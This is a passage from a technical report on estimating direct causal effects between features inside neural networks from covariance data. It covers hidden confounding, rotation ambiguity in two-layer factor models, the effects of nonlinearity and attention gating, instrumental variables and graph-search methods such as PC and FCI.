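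Features that the SAE never learned are also in the error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features of varying frequency. A TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of them and three other kinds recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. A rare feature usually adds little to an average covariance, but many together could add a lot. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the error is also often larger on text unlike the training data, so the amount of confounding may differ between datasets.

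Since both x and its reconstruction are observed, a researcher could compute the error and add all its coordinates to the graph. The latents and the error would then together determine the whole activation vector, so for a linear layer, regression would again merely return the weights.

### Two fully connected layers with shared hidden causes

Suppose that each of p upstream features X may affect each of q downstream features Y, and that k hidden causes L affect all of them. The hidden causes are independent and have variance 1. In matrix form,

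X = Γ_Xᵀ L + e_X
Y = Λᵀ X + Γ_Yᵀ L + e_Y.

Γ_X and Γ_Y contain the loadings, and the independent noise terms have diagonal covariance matrices D_X and D_Y. The latent-factor half-trek criterion cannot start on this graph because no feature qualifies as an auxiliary feature. All upstream features are parents of the target, and all downstream features have unknown incoming effects. The derivation below, which this report bases on standard factor analysis, shows that no method can determine the effects from the covariances.

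The full covariance matrix contains the same information as these three matrices:

Σ_XX = Γ_Xᵀ Γ_X + D_X
B = Λ + Σ_XX⁻¹ Γ_Xᵀ Γ_Y
R = Γ_Yᵀ V Γ_Y + D_Y.

B contains the coefficients from regressing Y on X, and R is the covariance matrix of the residuals. V = I − Γ_X Σ_XX⁻¹ Γ_Xᵀ is the part of the hidden causes' covariance matrix that X does not account for, and S is the symmetric square root of V.

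The downstream loadings enter R only through the product Γ_Yᵀ V Γ_Y. Take any orthogonal matrix Q, which represents a rotation or reflection, and define new loadings and direct effects by

Γ_Y′ = S⁻¹ Q S Γ_Y
Λ′ = Λ + Σ_XX⁻¹ Γ_Xᵀ (Γ_Y − Γ_Y′).

The new loadings leave R unchanged, because QᵀQ = I. The change in the direct effects offsets the change in the confounding, so B also stays the same. Every Q therefore gives a valid model with the same covariance matrix and noise variances.

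For typical parameters there are no other solutions, provided that each layer has at least 2k + 1 measured features. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) states the result needed here, which goes back to Anderson and Rubin in 1956. If removing any one feature still leaves two disjoint sets of features whose loadings each have rank k, the covariances determine the noise variances exactly and the loadings up to a rotation. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) relies on the same result. Rotating the upstream and downstream loadings together only redefines the hidden causes, so only the rotation of one layer's loadings relative to the other's remains unknown.

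With one hidden cause, Q can only be 1 or −1, so there are two solutions. With k hidden causes, where k is at least two, there are infinitely many solutions, and they form a family with k(k − 1)/2 dimensions, which is 45 for ten hidden causes.

### A numerical check

Two models each have three upstream features, three downstream features and one hidden cause that affects all six. In both models, the upstream loadings on the hidden cause are 1 and every noise variance is 1. Model 1 has no direct effects, and its downstream loadings are also 1. In model 2, all nine direct effects of upstream on downstream features are 0.5, and the downstream loadings are −1. The noise terms of the upstream features are e₁, e₂ and e₃, and e is the noise term of a given downstream feature.

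| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each downstream feature | L + e | 0.5(X₁ + X₂ + X₃) − L + e |
| The same, written out | L + e | 0.5L + 0.5(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + e |
| Its variance | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 2 |
| Its covariance with another downstream feature | 1 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 |
| Its covariance with an upstream feature | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The upstream features are the same in both models, so all six features have variance 2 and every pair has covariance 1 in either model. Regression gives 0.25 for every effect, which is wrong in both models. With one hidden cause, the regression coefficient always lies halfway between the two solutions, because replacing Γ_Y with −Γ_Y reverses the sign of the confounding.

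This graph is exactly at the dimension limit, with 21 parameters for 21 covariances. In the earlier count of six-feature graphs with nine direct effects and one hidden cause, 631 were identifiable. Barber and colleagues found another 265, including the two-layer graph, for which typical covariances leave several solutions, but only finitely many.

Measuring more features does not resolve the ambiguity. With 50 features in each layer and one hidden cause, there are still two solutions, even though the 2,500 direct effects are far below the limit of 4,850 for 100 features. The difference between the solutions for each effect shrinks as the number of upstream features, p, grows. If all loadings and noise variances are 1, the difference is 2/(p + 1), which is 0.5 for three upstream features and 0.02 for 99. A researcher looking for a few strong effects could ignore a difference of 0.02, but across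 99 upstream features these differences add up to 1.98, which is too large to ignore when estimating their combined influence.

### Separate hidden causes and wider ranges

The two-solution result assumes that the same hidden cause acts on both layers. Suppose instead that one hidden cause affects only the upstream features, with loadings of 1, and an independent one affects only the downstream features, with loadings of 0.5. If all direct effects are 0.25, the covariance matrix is the same as in models 1 and 2. Regression then gives the correct direct effects, but we can't tell from the covariances that this is the true model.

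Kang, Franks and colleagues (2023), in *Partial identification and unmeasured confounding with multiple treatments and multiple outcomes*, allow for both possibilities. Their theorem is the closest published result to the two-layer derivation. They also assume hidden factors behind several causes and several outcomes, and they prove that the confounding bias depends on a single unknown rotation. The bias is identifiable for every effect only if that rotation is known. They also derive a bound on the bias that is computable from the data.

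In the six-feature example, that bound is 0.25, so each effect lies between 0 and 0.5. If the two layers may have separate hidden causes, any value in this range is possible. The same applies to a single effect when two or more hidden causes affect both layers, but the range then depends on the loadings. Such ranges can be wide. Kang and colleagues simulated ten causes, six outcomes and three hidden causes, choosing the parameters so that the estimate without adjustment for hidden causes was 0 when the true effect was 1. In their study of air pollution and hospital admissions, the bounds without further assumptions included every plausible effect and some implausible ones.

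Other properties of the data may distinguish models with identical covariances. *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome* (2019) notes that shared confounding alone does not identify effects when the causes follow a linear Gaussian model, and identifies them by using a non-Gaussian outcome. In models 1 and 2, suppose the noise is symmetric but the hidden cause is skewed, with E[L³] = 1. The expected product of the three downstream features is then 1 in model 1 and 0.5³ = 0.125 in model 2. SAE latents are zero on most tokens and hence strongly skewed, so their third moments may be informative. The half-trek theorems use only covariances, so they do not cover this approach.

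### One absent edge

With one hidden cause, knowing that a single edge is absent is enough to tell which of the two solutions is right. For example, if upstream feature 1 has no direct effect on downstream feature 1, model 2 must be wrong, because it sets that effect to 0.5. This works for almost all parameters, because the two solutions differ on every edge unless a loading is zero.

The regression coefficient for the absent edge also gives the size of the bias directly. Let γ_i and d_i be the loading and noise variance of upstream feature i, and let δ_j be the loading of downstream feature j. Then

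λ_ij = b_ij − b₁₁ × (γ_i d₁ / γ₁ d_i) × (δ_j / δ₁),

where b_ij is the regression coefficient. The covariances within the upstream layer determine the first ratio, and the residual covariances determine the second. In the example, both ratios are 1 and b₁₁ is 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from all nine regression coefficients gives zero, as in model 1. The formula is also valid when the downstream features have a separate hidden cause of the kind described above. If the edge is in fact present, however, the formula spreads the mistake to every other effect.

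The latent-factor half-trek criterion doesn't certify this graph, because with only one edge absent there are still too few usable witnesses. It does certify the graph if upstream feature 1 affects none of the downstream features. Feature 1 can then be the auxiliary feature for each target, with the other two upstream features and another downstream feature as witnesses.

Identification requires more absent edges when there are more hidden causes. With k hidden causes, a downstream feature has k unknown loadings. If k upstream features have no effect on it, their regression coefficients are pure bias and give k linear equations for those loadings. Solving the equations identifies all effects into the downstream feature, provided the equations are independent. Kang and colleagues prove a more general version, in which they call pairs of features with no effect between them negative controls.

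If the equations are independent, a total of k(k + 1)/2 absent edges, rather than k for each downstream feature, is enough to fix the whole rotation and so identify the effects into all of those features. This total is three for two hidden causes and 55 for ten. Once the loading vectors are rescaled by S, the residual covariances already determine their lengths and the angles between them. So after k absent edges have fixed the first vector, fixing the second takes only k − 1, the third k − 2, and so on.

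It can also be enough to know that many edges are absent without knowing which ones. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) considers one cause with many possible outcomes, such as a disease that may affect the activity of thousands of genes. Hidden factors make the effects unidentifiable without further constraints. The effects can be identified if some outcomes are known to be unaffected, or if at least half of the true effects are assumed to be zero. In a neural network, the cause would be one upstream feature and the outcomes would be many downstream features. However, the theorem requires those zero effects to be exactly zero, and dense networks tend to have many small effects.

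### Absences guaranteed by the architecture

In a weight-sparse transformer, some edges are known to be absent by design. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The two neurons and two attention channels in their string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the zero weights need no further explanation because they contribute nothing to the model's behaviour.

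A zero weight rules out only a one-step connection. If one feature affects another through an unmeasured neuron, the semi-direct effect is not zero. Anyone who can look up the zero weights can also look up the rest, so these models are most useful for testing covariance-based methods against known connections.

Some effects are also guaranteed to be absent in ordinary language models. In a GPT-style transformer, a mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens. When the model processes a fixed text, a feature at a later token therefore cannot affect any feature at an earlier one, even through unmeasured features. A researcher estimating the effects of upstream features on downstream features at one token could add upstream features from the next token as negative controls. Kang and colleagues similarly use the rate of hospital admissions for chronic lung disease in the year before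 the exposure, which later pollution cannot have affected.

This use of the mask is this report's suggestion, not an established method. It requires later-token features that respond to the same hidden causes as the features under study. The language and topic of a text are likely to meet this requirement because they usually persist from one token to the next. The identity of the current word may affect the next token's features much less, which would make the equations nearly singular. If a hidden cause doesn't affect the next token at all, the bias it causes would remain. SAE error probably includes many such causes.

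## What nonlinearity does to covariance-based estimates

Every formula so far assumes that each feature is a weighted sum of its causes. Activation functions, attention and normalisation all break this assumption. The covariances still exist when responses are nonlinear, so the formulas still return numbers, but those numbers may no longer measure the direct effects the researcher wanted to estimate.

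### Slopes as average derivatives

Suppose that C = g(B) + ε_C, where g is a curve and the error is independent of B. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, prove under weak conditions that the slope from regressing C on B is a weighted average of the curve's derivative:

slope = ∫ ω(x) g′(x) dx, with ω(x) = Cov(1{B ≥ x}, B) / Var(B).

Here 1{B ≥ x} equals 1 when B is at least x and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative, integrate to 1, and are largest at the mean of B. The slope is therefore positive if g rises everywhere, however curved g is.

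When B is Gaussian, ω is the density of B, so the slope equals the average derivative E[g′(B)], a result known as Stein's lemma. For a standard normal B and g(B) = max(0, B), the derivative is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, so the slope is 0.5. With several jointly Gaussian causes, the vector of regression coefficients equals the average gradient. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) stresses that regression estimates this average, not the gradient at any particular point.

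The instrument ratio Cov(A, C) / Cov(A, B) also equals the average derivative, E[g′(B)], if A and B are jointly Gaussian and A is independent of ε_C. Under those conditions, Cov(A, C) = Cov(A, B) × E[g′(B)], even if a hidden cause links B to ε_C.

When an activation function has a jump and its input is normally distributed, the regression slope equals the average derivative plus a term for the jump. Many sparse models use such a function, JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. If the input is standard normal and the threshold is 2, the derivative is 1 on 2.3 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its average is therefore 0.023, but the regression slope is 0.131. The remaining 0.108 is the height of the jump, 2, times the density of the input at the threshold. Ordinary gradients omit this term because they are 0 just below the threshold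 and 1 just above it. *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators* (2026) proves a version of Stein's lemma that includes such a term.

Fitting a curve instead of a line isn't a safe remedy. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that a quadratic fit can give a slope with the wrong sign when the true response is not quadratic. For max(0, B) with B standard normal, the fitted slope at B = x is about 0.5 + 0.4x, which is negative for x below −1.25, although the function never decreases.

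### A feature that is usually zero

Latents of sparse autoencoders are far from Gaussian. Suppose B is 0 on 90 per cent of inputs and 10 on the rest, and C = max(0, B − 1). Then C is 9 when B is active and 0 otherwise. B has mean 1 and variance 9, and its covariance with C is 8.1, so the slope is 0.9. That is nine times the average derivative:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much does C differ per unit of B between the two values that B takes? | 0.9 |
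| How much does C change per unit of a tiny increase in B, averaged over all inputs? | 0.1 |
| How much does it change per unit of a tiny increase on inputs where B is active? | 1 |
| How much does C fall if one ablates B (sets it to zero) on an input where it is active? | 9 |

The slope correctly predicts the effect of ablation (0.9 × 10 = 9) but not the effect of slight steering. Guo and colleagues measure such gaps in real language models.

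The 0.9 comes from the weight function, which equals 0.1 everywhere between 0 and 10, even though B never takes a value in that range. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller extend their theorem to such gaps by joining the observed points with a straight line, so only the two ends of the line come from data. If C were 0.09B² instead, every covariance would stay the same, but the average derivative would be 0.18. Steering B to 20 would then raise C to 36, compared with 19 under the original function and 18 under the linear prediction.

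Even the agreement with ablation depends on B having a single active value. If B is 2 on 5 per cent of inputs and 10 on another 5 per cent, the slope is 0.89, which predicts that ablating B lowers C by 1.8 when B is 2 and by 8.9 when B is 10. The actual decreases are 1 and 9.

Using C's pre-activation, the number that enters its activation function, as the target partly avoids this problem. The pre-activation is B − 1, which is linear in B. The slope is 1, the derivative is 1 on every input, and ablation lowers the target by 10, so all three agree. A researcher who can compute pre-activations should probably use them for downstream targets. This works only for the last step of a path, because a feature in the middle affects later features through its activation.

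### Curved causes look like extra hidden causes

Curvature elsewhere in the graph can bias an estimate even if the effect of interest is linear. Let A be a standard normal feature, and let

B = A² + e_B
C = A² + e_C

with independent noise of variance 1. B has no effect on C, and the researcher has measured their only common cause. But A is uncorrelated with A², so a linear control for A removes nothing. The coefficient on B is Cov(B, C)/Var(B) = 2/3. The half-trek formula for this graph gives the same wrong answer, because subtracting linear contributions of A leaves A² in both residuals, where it acts as a hidden common cause.

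Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller add that if the cause of interest depends nonlinearly on the controls, some of the derivative weights can be negative, so an effect that is positive everywhere can get a negative coefficient. They recommend checking whether squares and products of the controls help predict the cause. This check is easy to run on a network, although the number of possible products grows quickly with the number of controls.

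Nonlinearity can also break the rank conditions behind the latent-factor half-trek criterion. Suppose a standard normal hidden cause L enters features 1 and 2 as L and features 3 and 4 as L². Then ω₁₂ω₃₄ = 1 × 2 = 2 while ω₁₃ω₂₄ = 0, whereas a single linear cause would make the two products equal. L therefore counts as two linear causes, L and L², and the criterion has to cancel both. If features respond to the same topic at many different thresholds, that topic could count as many causes.

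*Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (2013) proves that the rank constraints still hold when the hidden variables have arbitrary nonlinear relationships with each other, as long as the paths from the bottleneck variables to the measured features are linear.

Curvature can also make valid instruments give different estimates. Let A₁ and A₂ be independent binary features, with A₁ equal to 1 on half of inputs and A₂ equal to 1 on 10 per cent, and let B = A₁ + 10A₂. As before, C = max(0, B − 1). Turning on A₁ raises B by 1 but raises C only when A₂ is on, so the instrument ratio is 0.1. Turning on A₂ raises B by 10 and C by 9 or 10, depending on A₁, so the ratio is 0.95. Each ratio correctly describes the average effect of B on C over the range in which its instrument moves B. A test that assumes a single coefficient would reject the graph, even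 though every arrow in it is correct.

### Gating

In all of these examples, B has the same response curve on every input, but with attention the response can change from one input to the next. An attention head weights what it copies from each token by a number α between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. If C = αB, the effect of B on C is the value of α on that input.

Suppose α is 0.8 on half of inputs and 0 on the others, independently of B. The regression slope is then 0.4, which is the average effect but not the effect on any input. If a hidden cause sets both α and B, the slope need not be any kind of average of the effects. For example, suppose α and B are both 1 on half of inputs, and α is 1/3 and B is 3 on the other half. Then C = αB is always 1 and the slope is zero, although the effect of B with attention held fixed averages 2/3.

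The trek rule also fails when effects are gated. Suppose an instrument A with variance 1 affects B through one head, and B affects C through another. Both heads have weight 1 on the same 10 per cent of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Each effect averages 0.1, so the trek rule predicts a covariance of 0.01 between A and C. The actual covariance is 0.1, and dividing it by the covariance of A and B gives an estimate of 1 for the effect of B on C. If the two heads never had weight 1 on the same input, the estimate would be 0. The instrument ratio measures the effect of B on those inputs where A affects B, and these may be unusual.

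Since attention weights are observable, a researcher could group inputs by whether the head is open and analyze each group separately. According to Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, regressions within a regime estimate weighted averages of the effects in that regime, provided that the cause is independent of the other influences there. That condition is hard to guarantee here. Two independent features that can each open a head become negatively correlated among the inputs on which the head is open.

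### One linear model per prompt

Ameisen and colleagues deal with gating by holding the gates fixed. For a given prompt, they record the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation and treat them as constants. With transcoders in place of the multilayer perceptrons and the transcoders' errors added back, the resulting model reproduces all activations and outputs on that prompt exactly. The pre-activation of a feature t is then a sum over earlier nodes s, which include features, token embeddings and errors:

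h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st.

The coefficient w_st sums the strengths of all linear paths from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. These coefficients are direct effects in the sense of a structural equation model, and a backward pass computes them without covariances.

The coefficients depend on the prompt because the paths through attention heads scale with the attention pattern, although the path that runs only through the residual stream has a fixed virtual weight. Each prompt therefore has its own linear model and provides only one observation of it. Estimating covariances requires many observations, and pooling prompts mixes different models. Adding noise to earlier features while keeping the gates frozen would create the missing variation, but that would be an intervention, and it would only recover coefficients that the backward pass already gives.

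Freezing the gates also leaves out how they were set. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Their graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" token, but it does not show that a head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Attention scores depend on products of features at the two positions, so one feature's effect on the score depends on another feature's value, and no single coefficient between two features can represent this.

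A linearised model that matches the original network's activations may still respond differently to changes in them. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

To describe connections across prompts, they average. Besides the target-weighted version from the opening section, they define an expected residual attribution,

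E[1{a_j > 0} a_i] × V_ij,

where V_ij is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j. In the sparse example, the virtual weight from B to C is 1. The expected residual attribution is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the target-weighted version is E[BC]/E[C] = 9/0.9 = 10. The first is B's average contribution to C's pre-activation over all inputs, counting only those on which C fires. The second is its average contribution when C fires, with more weight on inputs where C is larger. Both are useful summaries of how much B contributes on real text, but making B more frequent would change the first without changing any weight in the network.

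Neither average works for inhibition, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together and both averages are zero, however negative the virtual weight. The covariance would in principle be slightly negative, but a typical feature in their largest dictionary is active on only about one token in 130,000. Two independent features this rare would fire together only about four times in 65 billion tokens, so it would take a sample of roughly that size to tell inhibition from chance. Even then, the covariance wouldn't distinguish inhibition from two topics that never occur together.

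### Linear effects with non-Gaussian errors

Some guarantees still hold if the direct effects are linear and only the confounding is nonlinear. Tramontano, Drton and Etesami (2024), in *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models Under General Confounding*, let hidden causes affect the errors in any way, but they need the full distribution of the data. If the mixed graph has no bidirected edge between two variables, their errors must be independent, not just uncorrelated.

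Call an ancestor u of a feature v removable if u is not a sibling of v, or if u has some other sibling that is not a sibling of v. Their theorem is that all direct effects in an acyclic graph are generically identifiable if and only if, for every feature v, there are

1. as many removable ancestors as v has parents, and
2. directed paths from these ancestors to the parents, one for each parent, with no node in common.

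A parent that is itself removable counts as its own path. This is because a wrong set of coefficients would leave part of some ancestor's error in the residual of v. If that ancestor is removable, the residual then depends on an error it should be independent of, which makes the mistake detectable from the data.

Suppose three features have the arrows A → B, A → C and B → C, with hidden causes shared by A and B (A ↔ B) and by A and C (A ↔ C). The graph has five edges, two more than the limit for three features, so infinitely many sets of effects fit any covariance matrix. The new criterion nevertheless identifies all three effects. A is removable for B because its sibling C is not a sibling of B, and both A and B are removable for C. The graph's only restriction is that the errors of B and C are independent, and generically only the true coefficients make them independent.

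Tramontano and colleagues estimate the effects by searching for coefficients that minimise a measure of dependence between the residuals. In their simulations on this graph, their estimator's error shrank as the sample grew, but a covariance-based estimator's error did not. On the instrument graph, where covariances suffice, the covariance-based estimator was more accurate, because covariances are easier to estimate than general dependence. Checking the criterion takes polynomial time. Most random graphs with 25 or 50 nodes and an edge density below 0.4 met the criterion, and denser graphs met it less often.

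If one hidden cause, such as the topic, affects every network feature, then all features are siblings and no ancestor is removable, so by the "only if" half of the theorem, no direct effect is identifiable under general confounding. This result does not apply to the earlier two-layer example, in which third moments told two models apart, because its confounding was linear. *Causal Effect Identification in LiNGAM Models with Latent Confounders* (Tramontano, Kivva and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete, polynomial-time criterion for identifiability when confounding is linear, the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, and the number of hidden variables is known. More effects are identifiable in this setting, but the guarantees depend on linearity throughout. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller construct slightly nonlinear examples in which every method of this type is badly biased even though the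 data cannot reject the linear model.

Sparse features pose a more basic problem. When a downstream latent is zero, its error term must exactly cancel its parents' contributions, so the error cannot be independent of the parents. Pre-activations avoid this problem too, but the theorem would still require their coefficients to be the same on every prompt. The theorem also excludes Gaussian errors and some cases in which one hidden cause acts linearly on four features.

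### Instruments without a linear model

If the effect itself is an unknown curve, an instrument may still recover it. Newey and Powell (2003), in *Instrumental Variable Estimation of Nonparametric Models*, study the model

C = g(B) + ε, with E[ε | A] = 0,

in which B and ε may share hidden causes. Averaging both sides over inputs with the same value of A gives E[C | A] = E[g(B) | A]. The data determine the left side and the distribution of B given A, and the task is to solve for g. The solution is unique exactly when no function of B other than zero averages to zero at every value of A. This condition is called completeness.

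For features with finitely many values, completeness is a rank condition, and the instrument needs at least as many values as the cause. Suppose B is always 0 when a binary instrument A is off, and is 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability when A is on. If C = max(0, B − 1), the average of C is 0 when A is off and 13/3 when it is on. These averages imply only that g(0) = 0 and g(5) + g(10) = 13. The true values of g(5) and g(10) are 4 and 9, but 6.5 and 6.5 fit equally well. *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Newey, 2013) explains that no test can establish whether completeness holds for continuous features in a fully nonparametric model.

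Curvature is also hard to estimate precisely, because averaging over B smooths it out. In Newey's example, where A and B are Gaussian and the true curve is constant, each higher-order term has 1/ρ² times the variance of the one before, where ρ is the correlation between instrument and cause. In the report's first instrument example, ρ² is 0.2, so the quadratic term would have five times the variance of the linear one. If the effect of A on B were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the factor would be about 400.

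Additive error is the assumption that networks are most likely to violate. It lets hidden causes shift C up or down but not change how C responds to B, and an attention gate changes that response. Newey mentions alternatives that let the error enter nonlinearly, though they impose other restrictions on the error, the cause and the instrument. All of these methods still need a valid instrument, which residual connections make hard to find.

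## When the graph is unknown

The half-trek criteria get all of their equations from edges that the graph leaves out. If a researcher leaves out an edge that exists, the formula still returns an estimate, which can be further from the truth than the estimate from a regression that ignores hidden causes.

### An unnoticed direct effect

In the first instrument example, A affects B with coefficient 0.5, B affects C with coefficient 2, and a hidden cause gives B and C an error covariance of 0.6. Suppose that A also has a direct effect of 0.4 on C, perhaps through the residual stream, and the researcher doesn't know about it. Then σ_AC is 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.4, and σ_BC is 2 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.3. The two estimates of the effect of B on C are

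instrument ratio: 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8
regression slope: 3.3 / 1.25 = 2.64.

The ratio justified by the half-trek criterion is less accurate here than the naive slope. Its error is the unnoticed direct effect of A on C divided by σ_AB, so a weak instrument makes the error larger. With these numbers, the ratio is more accurate than the slope only if that direct effect is between −0.2 and 0.3.

Adding the missing arrow corrects the graph but exceeds the edge limit, so the effect is no longer identifiable. For any guess ℓ at the effect of B on C, a direct effect of 1.4 − 0.5ℓ from A and an error covariance of 2.6 − ℓ reproduce the covariances exactly. Four of these solutions are:

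| | B on C | A on C | Error covariance of B and C | Error variance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a valid instrument | 2.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.68 |
| No hidden cause | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The truth | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B has no effect | 0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

All four graphs are consistent with A, B and C coming from successive layers, so layer order does not rule any of them out. Van Ommen and Mooij show that the graphs in the first two rows can produce the same covariance matrices, except on a set of measure zero, so more data on these three features would not distinguish them.

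A bound on the direct effect of A on C also bounds the effect of B on C. If the network's weights show that the direct effect of A on C is between −0.5 and 0.5, the effect of B on C must be between 1.8 and 3.8.

### What covariances reveal about the graph

With more features, a graph may imply equations that the covariances must satisfy. Many of these equations limit the rank of a block of the covariance matrix. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010), in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, proved exactly when a graph limits this rank. For two sets of features S and T, the block with rows S and columns T has rank at most r for all parameter values if and only if two sets of nodes, with r members in total, block every trek from S to T. A trek is blocked if its side leading to S contains a node from the first set or its side leading to T contains a node from the second. For almost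 all parameter values, the rank equals the smallest total size of two such sets.

Vanishing partial correlations are a special case. In the chain A → B → C, for example, B blocks every trek between A and C, which gives the earlier test σ_AC σ_BB = σ_AB σ_BC. Another special case is the tetrad constraint, that a two-by-two block of covariances has determinant zero. Four features that share one hidden cause and have no other connections satisfy such constraints even though no partial correlation among them is zero.

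Tetrads can test whether instruments are valid. Let A₁ and A₂ be independent features with variance 1 that affect B with coefficients 0.5 and 1. If they affect C only through B, the covariance block with rows A₁ and A₂ and columns B and C has rank one, so the ratio of the covariance with C to the covariance with B must be the same for both instruments. If A₁ also has the unnoticed direct effect of 0.4 on C, the ratio is 2.8 for A₁ and 2 for A₂. The researcher can then tell that the graph is wrong, but not which instrument is invalid.

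If A₂ also has a direct effect of 0.8 on C, both ratios are 2.8 and the wrong graph passes the test. This could easily happen in a network. Suppose an unmeasured feature D reads the same direction of the residual stream as B and affects C with coefficient 0.8. Everything that affects B then affects D in the same proportions, so all instruments for B give estimates that are wrong by the same amount.

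*Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2018) shows that rank conditions do not cover every constraint. Van Ommen and Mooij give a four-node example with the arrows a → b → d and hidden causes shared by a and c, a and d, and b and c. Two formulas give the effect of b on d, one using c as an instrument and the other using the residual of b. The graph's only constraint is that the two formulas agree. More generally, van Ommen and Mooij prove that if a graph passes the half-trek criterion, the equations left over after solving for the coefficients include every equality constraint the graph imposes.

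Even the full set of constraints leaves many graphs indistinguishable. There are 34,752 acyclic mixed graphs on four labelled nodes, and van Ommen and Mooij found that grouping them by their equality constraints gives 389 classes, with an average of about 89 graphs per class.

In some equivalence classes, the effect of interest is the same in every graph. Suppose that A comes from an earlier layer than B, and B from an earlier layer than C. A and B are correlated, but the partial correlation of A and C given B is zero. If B and C shared a hidden cause, controlling for B would normally make A correlated with that cause, so the partial correlation would not be zero. Barring coincidences, the regression of C on B therefore gives the true effect. The same pattern does not show that the regression of B on A does. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives an example in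 which a hidden cause of the first two variables in a chain biases the regression of the second on the first but leaves the partial correlation at zero.

### Search methods that allow hidden causes

Causal discovery methods search for graphs that fit such patterns. The PC algorithm starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge whenever it finds other variables that make the pair conditionally independent. It assumes there are no hidden common causes, but a related algorithm, FCI, allows them.

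FCI returns a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the graphs with the same conditional independences. Marks at the ends of each edge show which causal relations hold in all of these graphs and which remain open. An arrow from v to w means that v affects w, possibly through other variables. It does not give the size of a direct effect or rule out a hidden common cause. *FoundCause* (2026) points out that when one variable affects another and they also share a hidden cause, a correct FCI output does not mark the pair as confounded. Researchers need instruments for exactly these confounded direct effects. On the instrument graph, FCI finds no independences and leaves every mark open.

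*FoundCause* trains a neural network to detect confounded pairs of variables directly. The study scores methods by F₁, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are confounded and the share of confounded pairs that are flagged. On tasks like those it was trained on, the network scored 0.299, while FCI scored 0.197. When the experimenters hid a random 15 per cent of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets, none of the three methods they compared scored above 0.09.

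Rank-based methods also add hidden variables to the graph where the covariances require them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, applied one to questionnaires. People who would like to "study animal behavior" also tend to want to "conduct biological research", and the method adds an unmeasured interest to the graph as a cause of both answers. Zhang and colleagues mention features inside a neural network as another kind of unnamed hidden variable, but their experiments cover only questionnaires, robots and vehicles.

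### Faithfulness inside a network

Graph search generally assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data, or every drop in rank, follows from the graph rather than from a coincidence among the coefficients. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives a simple example of a violation. X affects Y with coefficient a, Y affects Z with coefficient b, and X affects Z directly with coefficient c. If ab + c = 0, the two paths cancel and X is uncorrelated with Z.

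That paper calls such cases very rare, which is plausible if the coefficients are independent of each other, but training adjusts a network's coefficients together. For example, if a middle-layer component learned to erase an early signal from the residual stream, that signal would have two cancelling paths to every later feature.

Cancellation can also hide confounding. In the example with features A, B and C, the partial correlation of A and C given B is proportional to δ − 0.5ω, where δ is the direct effect of A on C and ω is the error covariance of B and C. With δ = 0.3 and ω = 0.6, it is zero, so the covariances match those of a chain without hidden causes and the chain passes the partial correlation test. The regression slope and the instrument ratio also agree, at 2.6, although the true effect of B on C is 2.

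The usual defence of faithfulness is that an exact balance has probability zero when coefficients are drawn at random. But with finite samples, a near balance is just as misleading. If δ and ω are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, they differ by less than 0.02 in 2 per cent of cases, and 0.02 is roughly the margin of error with 10,000 independent samples. A set of 100 features contains 161,700 triples, so even a small rate of near violations could produce many wrong edges. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that reliable inference needs a stronger assumption, which keeps these quantities a minimum distance from zero, and that the parameters this assumption excludes need not be a negligible set. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) concludes that the stronger assumption is restrictive when there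 are many nodes, even for trees.

Deterministic relations cause a different failure. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X with no noise. Once X is known, Y carries no further information about Z, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge from Y to Z. It also deletes the edge between X and Z, because Y separates them, which leaves Z disconnected from both of its causes. In a network, this would happen if X and Y were readings of one signal that the residual stream carries unchanged from layer 5 to layer 8. It also happens when a researcher measures all the inputs to a layer, because they determine its outputs. Some search methods handle deterministic relations, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reports that the earlier ones it reviews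 don't allow for hidden confounders.

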